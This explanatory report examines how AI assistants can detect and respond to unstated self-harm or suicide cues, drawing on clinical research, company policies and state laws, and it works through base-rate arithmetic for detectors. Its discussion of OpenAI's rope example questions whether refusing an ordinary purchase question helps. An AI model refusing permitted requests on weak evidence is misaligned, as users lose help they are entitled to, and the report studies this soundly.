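# How an AI assistant should respond to crisis signals the user never states

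## What an unstated crisis signal is, and the ways an assistant can respond

An unstated crisis signal is evidence of possible self-harm, suicide risk or danger that a user gives an AI assistant without mentioning the risk or asking about it. This report covers general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people use for shopping, homework and code as well as for talking about their feelings. Because the user hasn't raised the subject, as they would by writing that they want to die, the assistant first has to judge whether the conversation suggests a risk, and then whether to bring it up with someone who asked about something else.

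A user might send a photo of their wrist and ask which of two watch straps suits them. The forearm has several marks that may be self-inflicted cuts, which the user doesn't mention. These marks are a cue, meaning one piece of evidence, but they are ambiguous because a pet, a job or an old accident could have left them. The assistant can discuss only the straps, or it can mention the marks, and either could be a mistake.

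### Suicidal ideation and self-injury

If the marks are self-inflicted, what they mean depends on a distinction that clinicians draw with some care. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life. Alberdi-Páramo, Rodrigo-Holgado and Díaz-Marsá (2026), in *Suicidal and self-harm behaviors in emergency psychiatry*, describe a range that runs from passive wishes, such as hoping not to wake up, to active thoughts with intent to act. Non-suicidal self-injury is deliberate damage to one's own body without intent to die. A person can have suicidal thoughts and never injure themselves, or injure themselves with no thought of dying. (The everyday term "self-harm" is broader and may cover injury with or without that intent.)

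Self-injury and suicide attempts usually differ in purpose too. Alberdi-Páramo and colleagues list seven functions of self-injury, including relief from an overwhelming emotion, self-punishment, and showing other people that something is wrong. For some people, self-injury also briefly quiets suicidal thoughts, but it does not lower long-term risk. An assistant that treated the forearm as evidence of a suicide attempt could therefore easily misread what the user is going through.

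It would also be wrong to dismiss the marks. The same review reports a strong association between self-injury and later suicide attempts, and warns that the two can be hard to tell apart because people are often ambivalent and their intent shifts. Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Psychological, social, and neurobiological correlates of non-suicidal self-injury and suicidal behavior*, cite an estimate that 22% of adolescents worldwide have self-injured at some point. They call self-injury a risk marker, but add that many people who self-injure never develop suicidal behaviour. Most of the research is observational, so it cannot show that self-injury causes the later risk. Even frequent self-injury does not reliably identify which adolescents will attempt suicide.

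Some systems for screening chatbot conversations already make this distinction. The flagging rules in *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations, treat self-harm as a reason for concern when it is recent and getting worse, when the user hints at losing control, or when there are also signs of suicidal thinking. Past self-harm that the user reports managing does not qualify. The rules assign passive thoughts of death a low level if they are clearly in the past and the next level up if they are current. The two highest levels require more, such as planning or preparation. Nearly all of these criteria depend on what the user has said. A photo of a forearm may show roughly how recent the marks are, but not frequency, control or intent.

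### Four kinds of signal

A cue can appear in an image, indirect wording, an ordinary request in a worrying context, or a pattern that builds up over many messages.

The watch-strap photo is an image cue. Unlike with text, a user who sends an image may not know what they have shown. They may have forgotten the marks were in frame or stopped thinking of them as remarkable, or they may have chosen that photo half hoping for a reaction. The picture looks the same in each case. Images have also received less attention than text. For example, *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, deals mainly with written conversation.

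The primer is more help on indirect wording. It contrasts explicit statements such as "I want to kill myself" with implicit ones that are harder to detect, and takes two themes from a psychological theory of suicide, the sense of being a burden on others and the sense of not belonging anywhere. For example, someone asking about care costs may write that their family would have it easier without them. This user has at least put the feeling into words, but the same words can come from someone who means only that they are worn out.

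A contextual signal is an ordinary request that becomes concerning because of what the user said earlier. For example, a user spends an hour describing a breakup, says they see no point in making plans, and then asks how to find a new home for their dog. Someone moving abroad might ask the same question. Alberdi-Páramo and colleagues include putting one's affairs in order among the preparatory behaviours that may signal rising risk, but people also do this for everyday reasons. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training meant to help ChatGPT recognize when earlier signs of distress change the meaning of such a request. Its stated goals include not overreacting in ordinary conversations.

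A pattern may contain no single striking moment. Over three weeks, a user mentions not sleeping, then dropping a course, then not answering friends, each time while asking about something else. If these remarks are in separate chats, the assistant can connect them only when the product carries information from one chat to the next. OpenAI does this with "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier safety-relevant context. A specially trained model writes them, and the company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern makes them relevant. Catching a pattern across chats therefore requires keeping some record of a user's apparent distress, which intrudes on the user's privacy in a way that looking at one photo does not.

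The kinds combine, of course. The wrist photo means more if it arrives at the end of those three weeks.

When a user does disclose a crisis explicitly, the assistant can respond to what they said without intruding. Saltz and Leibowicz summarise work by Santos and colleagues in which four licensed mental health professionals defined five behaviours for a safe reply to someone in crisis: acknowledging the risk outright, expressing concern, encouraging the person to seek help, naming a specific resource, and inviting them to keep talking. The example given for the first is "You are thinking about hurting yourself". The watch-strap user has told the assistant no such thing, so the list needs adapting for cases where the assistant is only guessing that there is a crisis.

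One likely reason people in distress don't say so is that they fear what will happen if they tell someone. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) analysed Reddit posts and then surveyed 202 people with recent mental health problems. People most often turned to chatbots because they feared burdening loved ones, being judged, or setting off consequences they could not control, and less because care was out of reach. Saltz and Leibowicz note that many people keep quiet to avoid one such consequence, involuntary hospitalisation. This evidence explains silence towards family and doctors better than silence towards the assistant, since the people surveyed had gone to a chatbot for support. But someone with those fears could plausibly have them in a chat too, particularly if they suspect that a person might read it.

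### The range of responses

An assistant that notices a cue has more choices than keeping quiet or sounding an alarm. From least to most intrusive, with the watch-strap photo as the example, they are:

1. Answer only. The assistant recommends a strap.
2. Answer with more care. It recommends a soft strap that will not rub, avoids joking about the photo, and does not mention the marks. Where a request could itself be dangerous, care also means leaving out the dangerous detail.
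3. Add a check-in, which is a brief, tentative remark or question about the cue, given together with the answer. The assistant picks a strap, mentions that it noticed some marks, and asks whether the user is all right.
4. Ask a direct question: whether the user is hurting themselves or thinking of suicide, in those plain words.
5. Give crisis resources, such as the number of a helpline.
6. Alert another person, who might be a friend, a parent or the emergency services.

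The order is rough, with positions four and five the most debatable, and an assistant can combine several of these in one reply. A blunt question about suicide leaves the user free to say no, while a helpline number under advice about watch straps implies that the assistant has already reached a conclusion. However, the number looks milder than the question, and software can attach one to any reply.

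Unlike the other responses, alerting another person takes the matter outside the conversation. Some crisis services practise active rescue, which means sending emergency services to a person, sometimes without their consent. When Saltz and Leibowicz reviewed company practice in early 2026, they knew of no AI company that passed self-harm cases to the police or to direct human support.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, launched that May, that lets an adult user nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation themselves. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, aiming to do so in under an hour. If they share the concern,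 the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way, with no chat details or transcript. OpenAI already alerted parents to signs of acute distress in teenagers whose accounts were linked to theirs.

Trusted Contact activates when a user seems to be talking about self-harm. A photo of a forearm sent without comment would probably not activate it, which seems right because such a photo establishes so little. For unstated signals, an assistant is mostly choosing among the first four or five responses.

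### False alarms and misses

An assistant can err by raising a concern with someone who is not at risk (a false alarm) or by saying nothing to someone who is (a miss).

Whether a response is a false alarm or a miss depends on the user's actual situation, not on how well the assistant read the cue. Suppose the marks on a user's arm are scars from self-injury that the user gave up years ago, and the user is now safe and well. An assistant that asks about them has identified them correctly but has still raised a false alarm. If a cat made the scratches but the user happens to be suicidal, saying nothing about the arm is a miss, even though the scratches weren't evidence of anything. Answering with more care is also a miss when the user is at risk, because the reply never mentions the concern.

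The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. An unneeded check-in causes a moment of awkwardness and perhaps some embarrassment, while an unneeded message to a relative could damage a relationship. Missed crises are harder to notice than false alarms because the user may simply thank the assistant for the strap advice and close the window, leaving no sign in the chat that anything went wrong.

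A detection system can't eliminate both missed crises and false alarms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) acknowledges in a footnote that the company has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. It compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

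### How common the signals are

The best-known figures come from the same OpenAI post, dated 27 October 2025. In an initial analysis, the company estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025), a newspaper report on the post, applied the 0.15% figure to more than 800 million weekly users to get about 1.2 million people.

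The first percentage counts people who had at least one such conversation in a week, while the second counts messages, so the other messages those people send that week lower it. Only the message percentage includes implicit indicators, and it combines them with explicit ones. OpenAI does not report the share of users who show only implicit signs, which would matter most here, and it cannot be worked out from either percentage.

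Both figures concern suicide, so they exclude self-injury without suicidal intent and danger from another person. The user figure also excludes passive ideation because it counts only signs of planning or intent. Both figures rely on indicators that a system detected, so they will include some people who were never at risk and miss people who gave no detectable sign. OpenAI calls the numbers its current best estimates and warns that they may change materially as its methods develop.

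In September 2026, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still relied on the October 2025 data for its estimate that more than a million users discuss suicide and self-harm each week.

The main newer measurement is independent of the company and covers mental health in general. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, ran a classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. Under a narrow definition, which required a real, identifiable person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, 0.21% of conversations qualified. Under a broad one, which required only that mental health be at least a minor topic, 4.90% did, about 23 times as many. The narrow definition excludes unstated distress by design, and a chat about watch straps would probably not meet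 the broad one either. The broad figure is also uncertain, because a check against human readers found that the classifier wrongly flagged about 5% of the conversations that had nothing to do with mental health, an error rate about as large as the broad estimate itself.

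## The rules AI companies and lawmakers have written

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, includes a rule for crises that users don't state (OpenAI, 2025). The version dated 27 October 2025 forbids the assistant to encourage or enable self-harm. The assistant should also tell the user that they are not alone and that people and resources can help, and it should always advise getting immediate help if the user is in imminent danger. The assistant should respond in the same way if the context "strongly suggests" that the user's life or safety is at credible risk, including when they haven't said they intend to harm themselves.

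OpenAI gives this section its highest level of authority, root, so neither users nor companies building on the model can switch it off. A shopping app that runs on an OpenAI model should therefore follow the rule as much as ChatGPT does. OpenAI also admits in the Spec that its models do not yet fully follow it.

In a post on sensitive conversations published the same day as the October 2025 update to its Model Spec, OpenAI said it had changed the Spec so that models would pay closer attention to indirect signals of self-harm or suicide risk. It described this as a more explicit statement of a longstanding goal.

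The wording requires strong evidence of a credible risk. OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for either condition, but it describes two kinds of case that qualify. One is an indirect expression, such as a user wondering whether everyone would be better off if they went away for good. The other is an ambiguous statement accompanied by concerning details about distress or harmful means. Both involve something the user wrote, but the list is only illustrative, so a photo could also count. A photo showing a few marks on a forearm, sent with a question about watch straps, would probably not be enough on its own. It would come closer if it followed weeks of worrying remarks.

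The rule does not cover cases below that threshold. OpenAI has separate guidance on mental health discussions, but it applies only to topics related to mental health, so it does not cover a question about watch straps. Some of it is still useful when the cue is weak. For example, the assistant should not offer a diagnosis or pretend to know what the user is going through, and telling the watch-strap user that they have been hurting themselves would do both.

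### The rope example

OpenAI illustrates the rule with a user who has lost their job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope. The approved reply acknowledges that the user is having a hard time, expresses concern for their safety and tells them they are not alone. It then urges them to contact a mental health professional or a helpline if they feel they might harm themselves. OpenAI prints only the start of the reply, which doesn't say where to buy a rope. The example's title describes a refusal, so the rest of the reply presumably doesn't either.

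The rejected reply opens with nearly the same words of sympathy as the approved one, then names the obvious kinds of shop. OpenAI counts it as a violation because it doesn't address the hint of self-harm. So in a case this worrying, the assistant has to bring up the danger, not just sympathize about the job loss.

OpenAI doesn't discuss the many possible replies between those two. Someone who can't pay the rent may be moving out and need rope to tie a mattress to a car roof. An assistant could ask what the rope is for, or ask plainly whether the person is thinking of suicide. The approved reply contains no question, at least in the part that OpenAI prints. It gives crisis resources immediately and mentions self-harm only conditionally, so the person with the mattress gets no answer about rope and isn't asked a question that would let them say they aren't suicidal.

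The value of the refusal itself is debatable. Anyone can find a hardware shop, so withholding the answer barely inconveniences the mover and does little to stop a user who is at risk. It might delay that user, and it keeps the assistant from treating the purchase as routine. But most of the protection in the approved reply seems to come from the concern it expresses, and a reply that asked a question could express that concern too.

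Two more examples in the same section involve a risk the user has not named. In one, a user who feels incredible after two nights without sleep asks for the cheapest flights to Iceland for the next day. OpenAI treats this as a prominent sign of mania. In the approved reply, the assistant encourages the user to rest and to talk with a professional or someone close to them, and it does not search for flights.

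The other example comes in two versions. In the first, a user believes that newscasters can read their thoughts but doesn't seem upset, and in the approved reply the assistant gently asks whether there have been times when the idea didn't fit. In the second, the user adds that the situation is starting to stress them out. The assistant now suggests talking to a clinician or someone they trust, and gives a crisis line in case they feel unsafe or are thinking of hurting themselves. The user has mentioned stress but not self-harm, so OpenAI is willing to have the assistant offer a helpline on little direct evidence of suicide risk. OpenAI is also more lenient about mistakes here, treating a failure to notice the stress as a "minor issue", while telling the user in the earlier example where to buy rope is a violation.

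### Asking about intent before refusing

A rule in the Spec's section on illicit behaviour may help explain why the rope reply contains no question. OpenAI tells the assistant to assume good intentions and help when a user's intent is unclear and nothing else forbids it. The assistant should never ask the user to clarify their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. For example, if someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a one-metre radius, the assistant should calculate it and add a short safety note. OpenAI lists it as a violation to ask whether the user really means to build the bomb. If the user says they want help building one, the assistant should refuse.

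This rule is about crime, and it forbids questions only when they are asked for a particular purpose. An assistant can ask whether someone is thinking of suicide to learn what support they need without breaking the rule, but it would be doing what OpenAI objects to if it made the question a test the user must pass to get shopping advice. In practice, the two are hard to separate if the assistant withholds the advice until the user replies, since a user at risk can just say no. OpenAI does not say whether it had this in mind when it wrote the rope example.

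The two sections also treat ambiguity in opposite ways. In the bomb example, the assistant should refuse only once the user states or indicates a harmful intent, but in the rope example the user's circumstances are enough. A plausible defence is that the user asking about rope is the one in danger, and people in danger often have reasons not to say so.

### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI has updated the Spec several times since, most thoroughly on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the new version's five underlying values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. A cue too weak to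 meet the self-harm threshold is one such situation.

The self-harm rule probably survives in substance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, with the hierarchy of authority fundamentally unchanged. Much of what OpenAI removed was detailed style guidance, whereas the self-harm rule is a root-level safety rule. However, OpenAI did move another root-level rule, on controlling the side effects of a model's actions, to a level that users can override. The overall similarity therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI kept the threshold's wording or the rope example, and the analysis above applies to the 2025 text.

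The revision does add a subsection that matters for patterns across chats. "Consider context carefully" covers how a model should handle earlier conversations, stored memories, files and tool results. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a report on a German site for IT professionals, the model should not use or mention context merely because it is available. It should weigh the benefit against the chance that the information is outdated, misread or will reach the wrong audience. The model should also keep what the user said separate from what it has inferred, and disclose its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive.

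OpenAI wrote these principles for personalisation in general, but they fit unstated crisis signals rather well. With the user whose passing remarks add up over three weeks, an assistant that follows the principles could say that the user has mentioned sleeping badly a few times and ask how they are doing. It should not tell them they have been depressed for three weeks, because they never said so. If the worst remark dates from last spring, the assistant should allow that things may have improved.

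The principle about audiences matters once a user has disclosed something. In OpenAI's example, a woman tells the model she is pregnant and later asks it to draft a message to colleagues. The message must not reveal the pregnancy. By the same reasoning, the model should leave a user's self-harm out of an email to their manager about sick leave.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach anyone what to do in difficult cases. That seems true of the pregnancy example, since hardly anyone would defend the leak. A harder case would be a user who talked about self-harm in the spring and now asks what to wear to a summer wedding. The assistant could suggest long sleeves without saying why, which might be considerate, or humiliating if the user worked out the reason. According to Mowshowitz, the guidance is that the model should use context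 silently or naturally where it can. But KIberblick reports that the model should also give full and accurate answers to questions about how it used context. If this user asked why it suggested long sleeves, the assistant would have to tell them.

The revised Spec also warns against paternalism. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI objects to a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because such a model replaces the person's judgment with its own. The model shouldn't follow requests blindly either. It should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, to consequences they have overlooked, or to a chance to think more deliberately. For example, it can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

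For unstated signals, the new passage favours telling the user about the concern over acting on it silently. If an assistant guesses that a user is suicidal and simply gives a vaguer answer, the user has no chance to correct the guess. The approved rope reply is better because the assistant says it is worried. But it also withholds the answer as if its guess were already right, and asking the user would fit the new passage better. The passage can't override a root-level ban on enabling self-harm, so the ban would still take precedence when the danger is strong enough.

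### Stricter rules for teenagers

In December 2025, OpenAI supplemented its general rules with principles for users aged 13 to 17. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), OpenAI commits to four principles. The assistant should put teen safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships and trusted resources, treat teens as teens (neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults), and be transparent about what to expect. If there is imminent risk, it should urge teens to contact emergency services or crisis resources.

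The same day's entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* adds that when "credible risks arise", the assistant should prioritise prevention and early intervention, offer safer alternatives, and encourage the teenager to involve parents, guardians or other trusted adults or professionals. OpenAI does not say that the assistant should act on weaker evidence with a teenager than with an adult. But early intervention and putting safety first both suggest that it should, since waiting for a strong signal is hard to reconcile with intervening early.

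One of these rules, that the assistant must refuse to help a teenager conceal harm, could apply to a request that only hints at self-harm. Suppose a 15-year-old asks how to hide some marks on their arm before a swimming lesson. The rule forbids helping if the marks are cuts but not if they are acne scars, so the assistant still has to judge first which they are likely to be. A teenager who is afraid of their parents' reaction may also stop talking if the assistant's first suggestion is telling their parents.

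OpenAI is introducing a model that predicts whether an account belongs to a minor. When OpenAI isn't confident of someone's age, it will apply the under-18 experience by default and let adults verify their age. It has chosen to accept that some adults will get the teenage rules by mistake. In contrast, its self-harm rule for the general population applies only when the context "strongly suggests" a risk.

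### Anthropic and Google

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character. The version Anthropic published in January 2026 has no equivalent of the rope example. Anthropic asks Claude to pay attention to users' wellbeing, including their long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic. In the closest example, a mild one, a user says that their boss will fire them if they can't fix some code, and Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. This is an ordinary request with a hint of distress, much like the cases in this report, and Anthropic leaves the decision to Claude's judgment.

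Anthropic lets users ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, but only if there are no risk indicators. A business that builds on Claude can't stop it from pointing users to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk. Anthropic is more cautious than OpenAI about inferring a user's age. Claude should adjust if there are signs that it is talking to a minor, but should avoid assuming a user's age from inconclusive information.

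Anthropic runs a separate detection system, which it described in a December 2025 post on protecting its users' wellbeing. A classifier, here a small AI model, scans active conversations on Claude.ai for potential suicidal ideation and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. When it flags a conversation, a banner appears with ways to reach human support, such as a helpline, even if the user hasn't said outright that they are suicidal. Some novelists will see the banner because the classifier also flags fiction, so Anthropic evidently tolerates a fair number of false alarms for this kind of response.

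OpenAI's rope reply includes the phone number in the response itself, whereas the banner supplies it separately while Claude answers the question or asks one of its own. The banner may suit a user who wants help without having to talk about it. But its wording is fixed and can't include the reason it appeared, and someone who had only asked about a watch strap might find that more unsettling than a tentative remark.

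Google's published policy guidelines for its Gemini app are narrower. They say that Gemini should not generate instructions for suicide or other self-harm, including eating disorders. This rule does not cover how Gemini should respond to a photo, a hint or a worrying pattern when the request itself is harmless.

### What state laws require

Two early American laws on companion chatbots, from California and New York, base operators' duties on what the user expresses. California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires an operator to have a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include a notice referring the user to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline, if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm.

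New York's law took effect slightly earlier, in November 2025. It requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation or self-harm that a user expresses to the companion, and to refer the user to crisis services once the system detects it. The law defines self-harm as intentional self-injury with or without intent to die, so it covers a user who writes about cutting but has no suicidal thoughts.

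Whether a hint counts as an "expression" is debatable. Someone who writes that their family would have it easier without them has arguably expressed suicidal ideation, and New York's duty to make reasonable efforts at detection suggests that an operator can't just search for the word "suicide". A photo of a wrist is much harder to fit into either law, because the user has shown something, perhaps by accident, without expressing anything about it. A question about rope after a job loss is somewhere in between. On the most natural reading, then, neither statute requires an operator to act on risk that it could only infer from circumstances. OpenAI's own rule goes further, and neither law prevents that.

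The laws don't clearly cover every general-purpose assistant. California's law covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. A chatbot with memory could plausibly fit that definition. The law exempts bots that businesses use only for customer service.

California also has a reporting requirement that may affect how companies handle ambiguous cases. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and they must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation. The number of referrals doesn't show how many of the users who received one were at risk, or how many at-risk users received none. A company worried about looking negligent could raise its total by adding a helpline number to more replies, whether or not the users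 needed one.

In New York, checking in on a user might count towards classifying an assistant as an AI companion. The state's legal definition includes asking unprompted, emotion-based questions that go beyond a direct response to the user. If someone only wants advice about a watch strap, asking whether they are all right fits that description. The definition also requires other features, such as retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the interaction, so one question would not make a shopping assistant a companion.

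## Reading the cue and estimating the chance of risk

A rule like OpenAI's depends on how strongly the context suggests a risk, so an assistant applying it has to estimate how likely the user is to be in danger. That estimate depends on what the cue shows and also on how common the danger is among all the people who might have sent the same thing, which is easy to forget when the cue is striking.

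### Questions to ask of a cue

The assistant can start by working out whose body or belongings the cue concerns. A wrist in a photo about watch straps is usually the user's own, but it could belong to a brother who is being given the watch or to a model in a shop's catalogue. "Which of these suits me?" shows that the wrist is the user's, but "Which of these looks better?" could be about anyone's. In text, worrying words may belong to a character in the user's novel or to a patient whose notes a nurse is tidying up. If the cue concerns someone else, asking how the user is feeling doesn't address it, although the user may well be worried about that person.

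The age of the marks also matters, because scars can remain after the behaviour stops. Redness, scabs or a dressing suggest recent injury, while flat, pale scars suggest something much older. Lighting, filters and skin tone affect how fresh a mark looks, and the photo may be old. *Profiles of Cognitive Appraisal of Non-Suicidal Self-Injury Scars and Their Clinical Correlates* notes that scars can outlast the behaviour, and cites pooled estimates that 17.2% of adolescents, 13.4% of young adults and 5.5% of adults over 25 have ever injured themselves. Since a person's lifetime history can't shrink with age, older generations presumably either injured themselves less or report it less. People acquire most of these scars in adolescence and early adulthood, so pale scars on a 45-year-old more likely date from a difficult youth than from a current crisis. They still raise the estimated risk somewhat,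 because past self-injury is a risk marker.

Even the self-injury pictures that people post on purpose mostly show old injuries. *Detecting Intentional Self-Harm on Instagram* (Scherr, Arendt and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research in which about two thirds of such pictures under one hashtag showed healed wounds or scars.

Marks on a forearm can have an innocent explanation, such as an accident, an operation, a skin condition, a cat, a rose bush, a hot oven or make-up for a play. In text, the alarming part may be fiction, or the user may need the information for work, as a pharmacist or a climbing instructor might. Some innocent explanation is always possible, so an assistant that only checks whether one exists will dismiss every cue. It should judge how well the explanation fits everything else it knows. An explanation that the user has already supplied, for example by asking last week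 how to stop a kitten climbing the curtains, should count for far more than one the assistant has to invent.

Finally, an assistant should look for other evidence both for and against danger, because anyone who has started to worry tends to notice only the evidence for it. For the user who asked where to buy rope, losing a job and falling behind on the rent both point towards danger, while a question about hiring a van would point away from it.

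### What specialists can tell from an injury

Forensic doctors, who examine injuries for the police and the courts, face the same problem with much better evidence, because they can see the whole body, touch the skin and question the person. *Self-Mutilation* (Mileva, Goshev and colleagues, 2023) reviews the features that suggest someone caused their own injury. Broadly, these are groups of shallow, similar marks in places the person can easily reach, together with difficulty explaining how they got there. Such features make self-injury more likely, but scratches from brambles could share some of them.

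The review's four cases show how much the doctors relied on seeing more of the patient and asking more questions. One man said his wife had spilt hot coffee on his forearm. The skin was evenly red, without the edges or trickles that a spill leaves. When he undressed, the redness followed the outline of his T-shirt and turned out to be sunburn. A photo cropped to the forearm would have shown only a red arm. The review also mentions a nurse who faked injuries with make-up.

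The other three people had injured themselves, but by the end none gave suicidal feelings as the reason. One man in custody first told a police officer that he wanted to die, then told the doctor that he had only wanted medication. Another had staged a robbery. A teenager whose parents had brought her for an unrelated examination had old scars and newer marks on her arm. When asked about them, she said she had been punishing her parents for keeping her from her boyfriend. Forensic doctors see an unusual group, so these motives are probably less common elsewhere. Still, the doctors could tell fairly well from the body what had caused the marks, but they had to learn the motive from conversation.

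The criteria have a weak basis, at least for some injuries. According to *Single stab injuries to the trunk in survivors of corroborated assaults*, the features that experts use to classify such a wound as self-inflicted, accidental or the result of an assault come mostly from autopsies. Fatal wounds may differ from those that people survive, and they are very different from faint marks in a phone photo. The criteria may also be circular, since the pathologists who decided which deaths were suicides may have relied on the same features that researchers later found to be typical of suicide.

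Cues in photographs are even harder to read. In *Comparison of superficial wound documentation using 2D forensic photography, 3D photogrammetry, Botscan©*, Massini, Ebert and colleagues (2021) put 42 stickers of wounds on a mannequin. Two qualified forensic pathologists examined it directly, and four trainees then worked from photographs or 3D models. The pathologists gave identical answers about the suspected mechanism, such as a sharp edge, a blunt impact or heat, for only 22 of the 42 wounds. Using standard forensic photographs, the trainees matched them exactly on 6 of those 22. Across the four ways of viewing the wounds, the match ranged from 23% to 36%, the lowest of any feature compared. The trainees matched the pathologists much more often on the edges of a wound, with 83% agreement from standard photographs.

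The study was small, used flat stickers and inexperienced readers, and did not count an answer as identical if it only left out a detail. But identifying how a mark was made is easier than what an assistant has to judge. Knowing that something sharp made a mark doesn't establish whether the person did it themselves, let alone why.

Hospital staff also miss cases when they see the patient in person. *Adolescent Admissions to Emergency Departments for Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors* found 42% of its adolescent cases only on a second search of emergency department records, because neither the triage notes nor the final diagnosis named self-injury or a suicide attempt. Some of that may be poor record-keeping. The paper also attributes it to busy departments, young people who don't disclose their intent, and adults who are reluctant to believe that a child's injury was deliberate.

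*Risk of mortality after emergency department presentation for self-harm among children*, a study from Wales, counts an injury of undetermined intent as self-harm if it is a cut to the forearm or wrist. That is reasonable for researchers who are counting thousands of visits and can tolerate some wrong entries, but an assistant talking to one person shouldn't treat the position of a mark as proof of self-harm.

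### What the base rate does to a good detector

Even if an assistant read cues very well, most of its alarms could be false, a problem OpenAI compares to testing for a rare disease. The base rate is the share of people at risk before anyone considers a cue. Sensitivity is the share of at-risk people the assistant flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else it does not flag.

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% screens 1,000,000 users, and the base rate of risk is 0.15%. Of the 1,500 people at risk, the detector finds 1,350 and misses 150. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 998,500 who are not at risk, or 9,985 people. The positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who are at risk) is therefore 1,350 out of 11,335, or 11.9%.

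The detector's numbers are invented. The base rate is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so the rate for unstated signals could be higher or lower.

Specificity has the largest effect on the result:

| Specificity | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 49,925 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 9,985 | 11.9% |
| 99.9% | about 1,000 | 57.5% |

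By comparison, raising sensitivity from 90% to 100%, with specificity still at 99%, increases the positive predictive value only from 11.9% to 13.1%. A company that wants its alarms to be right more often should therefore work mainly on recognizing innocent explanations, such as cats, old scars and house moves.

A flag is still useful. In the example, a flagged user has a 12% chance of being at risk, about 80 times the average user's, while an unflagged user's chance is roughly 1 in 6,600. Whether 12% is enough to say something depends on how much harm each kind of error would do and on how mild the response is.

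The base rate also varies by group. If the same detector runs only on conversations where 10% of users are at risk, about 91% of its flags are correct. This is one reason to give the same remark more weight after an hour of talk about despair than at the start of a shopping query.

The image detector that Scherr and colleagues built in 2018 had a much lower specificity than the one in the example. In testing, it missed 7% of pictures of self-injury and wrongly flagged 23% of the others. The others were random pictures of everyday subjects, not chosen to include cat scratches or surgical scars, which would presumably have been harder. The researchers then ran the detector on two days of real Instagram posts, and it flagged 30% of the pictures under one English hashtag for self-injury. If its error rates there were the same as in testing, only about 10% of the pictures showed self-injury and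 roughly two flags in three were wrong. Image recognition has improved enormously since, so those error rates are out of date, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector.

### Combining several cues

The same reasoning works for a single user, and is easiest in odds. A chance of 1 in 1,000 is odds of 1 to 999. Each cue has a likelihood ratio, which is how often the cue appears among people at risk divided by how often it appears among people who aren't. To update the estimate, multiply the odds by the ratio:

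new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Say that the chance of risk is 1 in 1,000 before the assistant looks at the photo, and that marks like these are 50 times likelier if the user is at risk. The odds become 50 to 999, which is a chance of 4.8%. Now suppose that the user has also said something bleak, and that this second cue is independent of the first, with a ratio of 10. The odds rise to 500 to 999, or 33%. (These numbers are illustrative too. The detector in the previous example had a ratio of 90% to 1%, or 90, and the same method gives the same 11.9%.)

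A ratio of 50 is generous. It would hold if, for example, 10% of at-risk users' forearm photos showed such marks and only 0.2% of other users' photos did. If 2% of other users' photos showed similar marks from cat scratches, kitchen accidents or old scars, the ratio would fall to 5 and the estimate to 0.5%. The estimate therefore depends as much on how common the innocent explanations are as on how alarming the marks look.

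Multiplying ratios is valid only when the cues are independent, meaning that one cue doesn't make the other more or less likely among users at risk or among users who aren't. Many cues aren't independent. Suppose the user with the marks later asks for a cream to fade scars. People at risk might ask this ten times as often as others, but anyone with marks on their arm, whatever the cause, is more likely to want the cream. Among people who already have marks, those at risk might ask only twice as often. The right ratio for the second cue is then 2, which brings the estimate to 9.1% instead of the 33% that a ratio of 10 would give. A second photo of the same arm would barely change the estimate.

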